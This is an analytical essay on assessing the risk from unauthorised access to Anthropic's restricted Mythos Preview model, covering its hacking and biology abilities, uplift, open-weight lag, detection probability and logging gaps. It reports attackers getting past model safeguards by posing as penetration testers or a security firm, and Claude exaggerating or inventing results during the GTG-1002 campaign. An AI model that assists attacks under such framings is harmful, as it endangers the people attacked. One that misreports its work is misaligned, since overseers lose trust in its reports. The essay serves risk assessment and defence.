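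The second was a set of published hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and making a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. Anthropic can therefore prove it had a file in April by publishing the hash that month and the file later. Until Anthropic releases the file, as Carlini and colleagues concede, the hash proves nothing about the contents, and the file could even be empty. They promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

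The Firefox test used part of the browser without its sandbox and some of its other defences, so a working exploit in the test would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. According to the Anthropic card, almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Overall, it used four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

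Cost affects how much of this an intruder could repeat. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, an average of up to $20 per run. At the deliberately high price of $100 per million tokens, the invented account's 14 million tokens would be worth $1,400, enough for about 70 such runs. Those runs would have about a 7% chance of including the one that found the worst flaw. At a lower token price, each run would have used more tokens, so the account would cover fewer runs.

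An intruder could also exploit known flaws, which can stay useful to attackers for weeks after the software's maker fixes them because many organisations are slow to install updates. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote exploits for such flaws without human help, starting from public information about the fix. One of the harder exploits took it less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas such work has usually taken a skilled researcher days or weeks.

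### The dispute over those claims

Critics have argued since April that Anthropic exaggerated. Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to write exploits.

It agreed with Anthropic about writing exploits. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, so the gap between the two models is somewhat uncertain from the index alone.

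Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that many of these comparisons used the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Such tests can't show which model is better. The lack of a catastrophe is stronger evidence about the likelihood of misuse than about ability.

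The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing's $100 million in usage credits became available at the same time. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them.

Epoch AI relays two objections that support this reading. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small models that anyone can download recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because recognising a flaw that someone has already announced is easier than finding an unknown one. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence"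 that the model was better at finding issues than earlier tools. But several AI tools had reportedly searched curl before, so there may have been little left to find.

The criticism therefore casts doubt on one part of Anthropic's claim, that Mythos Preview was a great leap over earlier models at finding flaws. It is still plausible that the model finds them about as well as an elite researcher, as Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, judged after using it. For an assessment of misuse, the exploit results matter more, because an attacker can do little with flaws they can't exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine these into complete attacks.

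### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic also tests its models against two thresholds for helping someone make biological or chemical weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns more capable people, such as a moderately resourced team with its own experts, and new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

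In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had reached the CB-1 threshold. The company judged that the model could give specific, useful information and save even experts a lot of time, so it protected the model as though it might have reached the threshold. It concluded that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold.

Much of the evidence came from more than a dozen specialists who tried to get dangerous help from a version of the model without safeguards. They rated the help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two of the biology experts gave the model a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability, and would have taken the ratings as a sign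 of CB-2 only if at least a third of the experts had given a 4.

The specialists found the model fast and wide-ranging but poor at judging which ideas would work. It tended to suggest complicated plans rather than simple ones, presented guesses as confidently as established facts and seldom challenged a user's mistaken assumption. Several thought it helped most in subjects the user knew least about. One of them cautioned that this might be partly an illusion, since people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field.

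Anthropic also ran a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no weapons background, wrote out a difficult, already published laboratory procedure. Graders checked each answer for 18 possible errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. Biologists using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. No participant produced a complete procedure.

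The groups had only 12 and 10 members, so the difference between the models is uncertain. An earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, but had an extra day. Even with a perfect written procedure, someone would still have to do the laboratory work, which is hard even for experts.

In a second trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours each to plan a biological catastrophe with Mythos Preview's help. Outside experts judged that no plan both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. The model did better on a narrower test of designing biological sequences, where its average score put it in the top quarter of human specialists. The evidence on chemistry is more limited and comes mainly from two experts, whose findings resembled those of the biologists.

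According to Anthropic's card, the company monitored approved users' cybersecurity requests to Mythos Preview but did not block them, because defenders needed to make such requests. It applied strong real-time filters for biology and chemistry. If the April group reached the model with these safeguards in place, tests without safeguards are a fairly good guide to the help it could have got with hacking, but probably overstate the help it could have got with biology.

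### Significant help below the threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, describes a more capable model. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities. It judges that the model does not cross CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced actors.

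A model can give capable actors significant help and still fall short of CB-2, a threshold about helping such actors, because Anthropic uses CB-2 to mean help that lets a team do something previously beyond it. Suppose a state laboratory would have developed a new weapon in six years and, with the model reading papers and drafting plans, does it in four. The model has helped significantly, but the laboratory already had the people it needed, so this help falls outside CB-2. Now suppose a smaller team lacks the one rare specialist who can tell a workable design from a hopeless one. If the model can take that specialist's place, it gives the team the kind of help CB-2 concerns.

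In April, Anthropic admitted that its wording did not make this clear. It wrote that, under a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already provided "significant help" to such teams by making them more productive, and that it expected to revise the policy. By September, it was describing CB-2 as the point where a model could functionally replace rare expert talent.

The distinction is reasonable, but it requires a good deal of trust in a company that clarifies a threshold as its models approach it and then judges for itself whether they have crossed it. A leak could also still be harmful if the model falls short of CB-2. If a hostile state obtained such a model without safeguards, saving two years could matter greatly. An assessor should therefore consider the kind of help described and who might receive it, as well as whether the model was judged to have crossed the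 threshold.

### Newer models

Mythos Preview is no longer Anthropic's most capable model. In the June card, Mythos 5 scores modestly higher on cybersecurity tests. In one set of complete simulated attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's figures as listed by Epoch AI.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes their overall cybersecurity abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. They match or exceed Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests. On biology and chemistry, Anthropic again concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model reached CB-1 but not CB-2. These are mostly the developer's own measurements, whereas the best evidence on Mythos Preview includes measurements by AISI.

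Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the public with stricter safeguards and gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1. Someone who stole the weights of the public version would have the restricted model too, since the filters that separate the two run outside the weights.

Model names are also a poor guide to ability over time. AISI points out that the estimate of what a model can do can change with a later version of the same model, even without a new release. An assessor should record which checkpoint the outsiders reached and when, then look for tests of that checkpoint.

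## What the intruder gains over other tools

Tests of what a restricted model can do don't show how much it adds to the tools an intruder already has. Search engines, ordinary paid AI models and models that anyone can download may give them most of the help they need. To judge what the access changed, an assessor has to compare the intruder's chances of success with the restricted model and without it.

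Uplift is the difference between those chances. For a stated person and a stated task,

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative.

If a thief has a 20% chance of breaking into a certain company with the best alternative they could really get and use, and a 35% chance with the restricted model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The best alternative depends on the person, because a teenager usually can't hire specialists the way a government can.

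The task also needs a deadline, such as one week, so that time saved by the model shows up as a higher chance of success. Without a deadline, a skilled team that would eventually break in anyway would show no gain, even if the model saved it a month.

Researchers sometimes report uplift as a ratio, which can give a very different impression from the absolute increase. Raising a chance from 0.1% to 0.4% quadruples it but adds only 0.3 percentage points.

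The comparison with other tools became prominent in a debate about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that critics should measure these models' marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. In its six-step framework, an analyst names the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model, gives evidence of what the model adds, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the research on misuse had skipped some of these steps, so it couldn't show how much risk open models added.

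In assessments of unauthorised access, open models become part of the baseline of tools an intruder already has, and the restricted model is the addition. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Two assessors can agree about every test result and still disagree about uplift because one assumes the intruder already has more capable tools.

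### One model, three users

Suppose a hobbyist, a criminal group and a state intelligence service each get two weeks with the same restricted model. Each wants to take over the network of a small company with no security staff. The chances below are invented.

| User | Chance with the best alternative | Chance with the restricted model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 2% | 32% | 30 points |
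| Criminal group | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| State service | 90% | 94% | 4 points |

The hobbyist gains the most because they start with almost nothing. The state service would probably break in without a model, so no model could raise its chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

A model adds most for people who are just short of succeeding without it, so the order can reverse with a harder target. Against a well-defended power company, the hobbyist might have no real chance even with the model, while the state service's chance of success might rise from 20% to 35%.

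The largest uplift may not produce the most harm. If the hobbyist attacks one small company and the criminal group attacks 100, the model adds an average of 0.3 break-ins for the hobbyist and 15 for the group. The group also knows how to turn a break-in into a ransom payment. The state service's extra 15 percentage points against the power company could do even more harm, because a long blackout can kill people.

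Cynthia Kaiser, then a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said in 2024 that AI could take a beginner to the intermediate level and that "even the most sophisticated adversaries can be more efficient" (FedScoop, *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’*).

An assessor often doesn't know who the intruders are, but can still describe what they might be like. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. The assessor needs to judge technical skill and subject knowledge separately, since a good programmer may know no more biology than anyone else.

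Public accounts of the April group cover little of this profile. One member worked at a contractor that evaluates AI models, which suggests some technical skill, and the group had at least two weeks. No public account describes its funds or its knowledge of biology. With gaps like these, it makes sense to estimate uplift for several plausible profiles rather than for one average intruder.

### The case for thinking the access matters little

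Anyone can already use an open-weight model without the developer's permission, monitoring or safeguards. If open models can do nearly as much as a restricted one, an outsider who gets into the restricted one gains very little. On this view, the April incident was mainly an embarrassment for Anthropic.

The argument holds only if open models are about as capable as the restricted one, attackers can run them, and any lead the restricted model has is too short to matter. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

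### How far open models lag

The best estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking comes from AISI, which tested leading open models on individual cyber tasks and simulated networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed similarly to leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

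Other evaluations also put the lag at months rather than years. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on benchmarks in five subjects and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading models overall (CAISI, 2026). CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

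These results weaken the case for treating a restricted model as wholly out of reach, but a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability, and could determine whether a model can finish an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview but never completed AISI's simulated network attack, which Mythos Preview sometimes did.

Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tests. Open models that follow the trend with AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months would therefore take 11 to 14 months to match it, which means between March and June 2027. Without Mythos Preview's lead, the same lag would give a date between early August and early November 2026. Epoch AI's interval for the lead runs from 3 to 13 months, so open models could match Mythos Preview anywhere between November 2026 and December 2027.

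Some experts expect open models to catch up sooner. In June, AISI warned that open models could soon have hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos (MLex, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). The computer scientist Stephen Casper thinks an open model as good at hacking as Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 might arrive by around Christmas (interview in Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026). His estimate starts from a lag of about six months and does not adjust for models that were ahead of the trend.

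At least in April 2026, Mythos Preview was ahead of the other tools available to an intruder. AISI estimated that the best open models were then roughly as capable as closed models from late 2025. For many people, the best alternative to Mythos Preview would have been a closed model on public sale, such as Opus 4.6, provided they could get past its safeguards.

The gap may be smaller in biology. OpenAI tested its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. According to Zhang, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. The best open and closed models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. But a test can't show much of a gap when all the models score close to experts, and answering questions is easier than doing the laboratory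 work.

### Whether attackers can run the alternatives

Large open models are easy to download but difficult to run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and retraining the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. They conclude that misuse of these models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. Several of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

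Hardware is a constraint only for people who want to run a model themselves. Many companies host open models and charge by the token, and open models are much cheaper to run than closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The host may keep logs, but a user can hide their identity by using a stolen API key.

Casper says retraining an open model to remove its safeguards or sharpen a harmful skill costs "hundreds or a few thousand dollars, at most". Most people don't need to do this, because others upload altered versions for anyone to use. Casper counts 15,000 uncensored models on Hugging Face. Tech Against Terrorism, a UK non-profit, found more than 29,000 entries on the site that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist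 operations*.

Tech Against Terrorism also tested how readily more than 130 models would help with terrorism. It compared Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B with a copy that had its refusals removed. The original scored 97 out of 100 for safety and the altered copy about 3. But Tech Against Terrorism notes that its benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, "not whether a person could act on it". Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is weak by current standards, and a model that complies with every request gives no uplift if its answers are no better than a web search.

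### ARTEX and attacks without a restricted model

Attackers were already using ordinary models on a large scale by the autumn of 2026. Many did so through ARTEX, the open-source framework that Amazon linked to the theft of model keys. According to an FBI alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a user describes a goal in everyday language and ARTEX turns it into commands that several AI agents carry out. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so it connects to outside ones, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi.

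The FBI writes that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because of their balance of abilities, low cost and lack of visible guardrails. The models did not refuse when users described an attack as penetration testing, which is breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

Intruders sometimes went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as administrator rights, in under three hours. The FBI traces malicious use back to at least August 2026 and lists targets in ten sectors, including finance, government, energy and healthcare. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, intruders took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

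The alert's largest number should be treated with caution because the FBI later changed its wording. The FBI first wrote that an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing computers, had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate accounts that organisations hold on a cloud service. Four days later, in a statement quoted in News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), it described "attempted authentication" against them, meaning attempts to sign in. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) also gives attempted sign-ins, while Infosecurity Magazine (2026) repeats the earlier wording.

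The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised tenants, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). That is about 7% of the 2,250 targeted. Another security company, CrowdStrike, linked ARTEX to a Chinese espionage group that attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. Investigators may have missed some break-ins, so the true success rates could be higher. Even at these rates, an attacker who can easily try thousands of targets will get into many of them.

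Taking down the original ARTEX made little difference, because copies and a paid version still circulate. According to the FBI, the developer published the tool in July and withdrew it on 8 October. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer denied responsibility for the crimes. By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count excludes any behind a firewall.

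ARTEX is strong evidence that serious misuse doesn't require a restricted model. A cheap and compliant model can find neglected systems and attack them with well-known methods. The methods listed by the FBI include using passwords left in a website's code and accessing services that don't require a login. The FBI described the threat as "familiar techniques at machine speed", according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026).

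The alert is weaker evidence about uplift because it contains no comparison between ARTEX users and similar attackers using older tools. The FBI writes that people with minimal expertise can run complex operations with ARTEX, but investigators have identified an experienced espionage group among its users. Nobody knows how many of the victims would have been compromised by ordinary automated attacks.

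It also leaves open what a stronger model would add. Attackers may have chosen DeepSeek, a cheap model, because they have little use for a better one, at least against neglected systems. But they may also have chosen it because stronger models refused to help, cost too much or were unavailable. In at least one case, security software on the victim's machines blocked the agents' attempts to reach the servers that control the network. A model that can write exploits for flaws nobody has fixed might have got further there. The value of unauthorised access therefore depends on how much the model helps against targets that ARTEX's users can't already break into.

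### A state group with an ordinary model

The GTG-1002 case gives some idea of what a more capable user gets from a model on public sale. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, a group it believes the Chinese government sponsors. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary of Anthropic's account by the law firm Paul Weiss, the group tried to get into about 30 organisations around the world, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing defences.

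Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. People chose the targets and stepped in for a few important decisions. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. It also found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

The 80 to 90% figure is the share of the work Claude did, not a gain in the chance of success. If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run 5 to 10 times as many operations. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people had to check Claude's claims, some of which were false. A state group with plenty of trained staff may have been able to break into the same few organisations without Claude.

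Claude mostly added labour. The group relied largely on common, freely available hacking tools. In a later analysis of malicious activity, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used a similar number of techniques to medium-risk actors. The company attributed the score to the way the attackers used an AI agent to link the stages of the attack.

Several security researchers doubted the account when it came out. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses or files, that companies normally release so that others can check a claim and look for the same intruder. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, didn't believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else did. Others pointed out that Anthropic benefits from a story that makes its product look powerful.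 Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which first claimed that the model made thousands of requests per second.

The later ARTEX cases make the general picture more believable, because several security companies and the FBI have now described attacks that AI agents largely carried out, but they don't confirm Anthropic's percentage. The case suggests that an assessment of unauthorised access should consider how many more targets a capable group could now attack at once, as well as whether it could have done the task anyway.

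### What a few months' lead is worth

Early access to a restricted model matters in computer security because attackers often can't do the same damage with a free model a few months later, after defenders have had time to fix flaws. Project Glasswing gave software makers a head start for this reason, and anyone who gets into the model early takes away part of it. Suppose a flaw exists in April and the software's maker fixes it in July. Someone who finds it with the restricted model in April can exploit it for three months before there is a fix, while someone who finds it with an open model in November can only attack organisations that haven't installed the update.

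Against organisations that are slow to update, early access to the model lets an intruder cause harm sooner but does not add much to it. Early access helps the intruder most against well-run organisations that update promptly, which are also the hardest for attackers using cheap models to enter.

An estimate of uplift should therefore specify a date as well as a person and a task. Uplift falls each time a comparable model goes on sale and almost disappears once a free model is equally good. This is true both for an intruder who has only an account and for a thief who has copied the weights, even though the copy works forever. But if an intruder found a flaw while the model was still ahead and used it to install a hidden way back into a network, that access can last much longer than the uplift.

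AISI warns that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder. The shrinking gap also shortens the period in which unauthorised access gives an intruder an advantage over other tools, so a single leak matters less even though the overall danger is greater.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to use either the model or only the alternative. Hong and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or the internet alone. The participants then attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material.

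The main outcome was completing the core tasks of that process. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the measured uplift was about −1.4 percentage points.

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. A 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from about 10 percentage points lower with the models to about 7 points higher. A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the models had raised the success rate to about 22%, more than three times the rate without them.

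The group with AI did somewhat better on individual tasks, with higher success rates on four of the five. A combined analysis estimated that its chance of success on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the other group, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. Hong and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main results, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had chosen beforehand.

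The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which is a newer model. The trial also tested novices, whereas Anthropic's exercises suggested that Mythos Preview can help even experts, at least on paper. No comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model appears to be public. For an intruder with no training, an assessor can reasonably start by assuming a small uplift in biology and raise that estimate for newer models, but the trial gives no basis for deciding by how much.

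Casper cites a case in India in which people had asked AI models about making compounds such as ricin, a poison. He takes it as a sign that some capability exists. But uplift depends on whether the answers took them further than published sources would have, and the fact that they consulted a model can't establish that on its own.

### Which models a first major attack may involve

Casper's interview concerned *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a study that he, Kamachee and colleagues published in October 2026 at Harvard's Belfer Center. The study examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions. Casper defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects it to involve either an open-weight model or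 a closed model with poor safeguards.

He reasons that developers of closed models can combine the usual safeguards with training data that leaves out dangerous material. He thinks a developer who does all of this well can make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly secure. Open models lack most of these protections.

Few people can use a restricted model and its developer watches them, so it normally seems among the least likely to be used in such an attack. Unauthorised access can turn it into the kind of model Casper worries about, a very capable closed model with poor safeguards. This happens if the outsiders reach a version that runs without filters for testing and nobody is checking the logs.

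The prediction also covers all possible attackers together, so it is a poor guide to any one intrusion. Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers use open models, which raise each person's chance of success by one percentage point, while ten intruders use a restricted model that raises theirs by ten points. If everyone makes one attempt, open models add ten successful attacks on average and the restricted model adds one. The first attack would then probably involve an open model, even though the restricted model increases each user's chance of success by ten times as much.

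## What it means that no malicious use has been found

When people gain unauthorised access to a company's model, the company often reports finding no sign of misuse. How reassuring this is depends on where the company looked and on its detection probability, the chance that its investigation would have found malicious use if there had been any. Investigators can usually only estimate that chance roughly.

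### Four claims that sound alike

Reassurances after unauthorised access can mean at least four different things. The table compares these meanings with what Anthropic said about the Mythos case in April 2026.

| Claim | What it would take to support it | Does the April statement support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The access did not affect the developer's own systems | Checks of the developer's networks and accounts | Yes, provisionally: Anthropic had seen no indication of any effect |
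| Investigators found no malicious prompts | A search of the intruders' prompts and the model's answers | No, it mentions no such search |
| Nobody has traced any harm to the model | Investigations of attacks on other people | No |
| Nobody used the model maliciously | Full records of what the intruders asked and what they did with the answers | No |

An assessor learns little about misuse from the first claim. It would still be true if someone had used Mythos Preview to write an attack on a hospital's network, because that attack would not have touched Anthropic's own systems.

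The second and third claims can both be true when the fourth is false. Suppose an intruder gets Mythos to write a working exploit in April by presenting the request as routine debugging, then uses it against a hospital in June. Reviewers who read the prompts see nothing wrong. The hospital's investigators may recover the exploit, but they can't normally tell from the code which model wrote it, so they never connect the attack with Mythos.

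Even careful readers can mistake an absence of reported harm for an absence of harm. The machine-generated text in the OECD monitor's entry reads "no direct harm has occurred yet", but press coverage could support only the claim that nobody had reported any.

Anthropic has since come closer to making the second claim. In a threat intelligence report covering December 2025 to August 2026, it wrote that attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos" (Anthropic, 2026). It added that safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to do harmful hacking tasks. This is less reassuring if someone reached a version without those safeguards.

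Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August probably gives more detail on the April case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises the report. According to the article, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and rate training examples, exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic received an outside tip in April and contained the access within 90 minutes.

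The Next Web doesn't connect these contractors with the Discord group, but the month, the model, the contractor and the length of access all match. If it is the same case, Anthropic has now confirmed the access and roughly how long it lasted, and tests of the model without filters would be a better guide to the biological help the group could have got. But the reassurance The Next Web reports is again mainly of the first kind, that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

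### What a clean search is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability given new evidence, here a search that found nothing. For example, an assessor might put the chance of malicious use at 10% before the search (an invented figure), and the search might have a 50% chance of finding malicious use if there was any.

Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve malicious use, and the search would detect it in 50 of them. It would find nothing in the other 50, or in the 900 cases without malicious use. So of the 950 cases where the search finds nothing, 50, or 5.3%, would still involve malicious use.

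If *m* is the chance of malicious use before the search and *d* is the detection probability, the chance after a clean search is

*m*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*m*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *m*)].

The table applies this to searches of different quality, always starting from 10%.

| Detection probability | Malicious cases missed, out of 100 | Clean results, out of 1,000 | Chance of malicious use after a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|
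| 90% | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

Finding no misuse removes most of the worry if the search had a 90% chance of detecting any that occurred, but hardly any of the worry if the chance was 20%. A company could announce "no malicious use has been found" in either case.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. If the outsiders had come from a forum for ransomware gangs, an assessor might start from a 50% probability of malicious use. A search that had a 50% chance of detecting such use, and found none, would lower that probability only to 33%.

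Detection probability tends to be lower than people expect because a search has to succeed at several steps. Suppose there was one malicious session, meaning one continuous exchange with the model. There is an 80% chance that the logs contain it, a 70% chance that an automated filter flags it if they do, and a 90% chance that a human reviewer then recognises it for what it is. The detection probability is

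0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 50%.

A second search helps if it can find what the first one missed. If two searches each have a 50% chance of finding any misuse that occurred, and they fail independently, together they have a 75% chance, which would lower the 10% probability of misuse to 2.7% if neither found anything. But if both rely on the same incomplete log, the second will also miss whatever was never recorded.

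Investigators can measure part of the detection probability by planting test cases. For example, a colleague writes 20 malicious sessions and mixes them into the log. The investigators then search the log without knowing which sessions were planted. If they find 15, the estimate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%. The test covers only the kinds of misuse that the colleague thought of, and it can't measure the chance that the log is incomplete.

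### When reviewers read only a sample

Reviewers who can't read a whole log may read a random sample of sessions instead. If they read *n* sessions and find nothing malicious, the true share of malicious sessions is below about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence (the rule of three). For 300 sessions, the limit is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%.

If a share *p* of sessions is malicious, the chance that *n* random sessions include none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so finding no malicious sessions would be surprising if the share were higher than that. For example, if 1% of sessions were malicious, a random sample of 300 would miss them all about 4.9% of the time.

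In a log of 20,000 sessions, one per cent allows up to 200 malicious ones, and a single session may be enough to produce a working exploit. To have a 95% chance of including one particular session in the sample, reviewers would have to read 19,000 sessions, or 95% of the log.

The limit applies only to sessions that could have been sampled. Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 sessions ran through a server that kept no logs, and reviewers drew their 300 from the other 15,000. If they found no malicious use, the limit would be 150 malicious sessions among those 15,000, but all 5,000 unlogged sessions could also be malicious. The same problem arises if reviewers pick the busiest accounts, because they would miss an intruder who used the model sparingly.

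The limit also holds only if reviewers recognise every malicious session they read. If they miss half of these sessions because the requests are disguised, the limit doubles to 2%, or 400 sessions in 20,000. If they recognise only one in five, it rises to 5%, or 1,000 sessions.

### Why an investigation may miss misuse

Sometimes logs are missing because someone switched them off by mistake. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's biological filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where people talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people held roughly 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had disabled the filters and the logging of what they would have flagged.

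Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it later used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people had typed for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers from a model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

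Malicious use is hardest to rule out in the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, and that person's harmful requests would have looked like ordinary work. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts, then by the rule of three, more than 30 of the 378 could still be malicious.

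Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk of real harm, partly because most of the conversations were short. This argument is reasonable for biology, where a brief exchange is usually a small part of the work. But the search covered only biological content, so it provides no evidence about hacking. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

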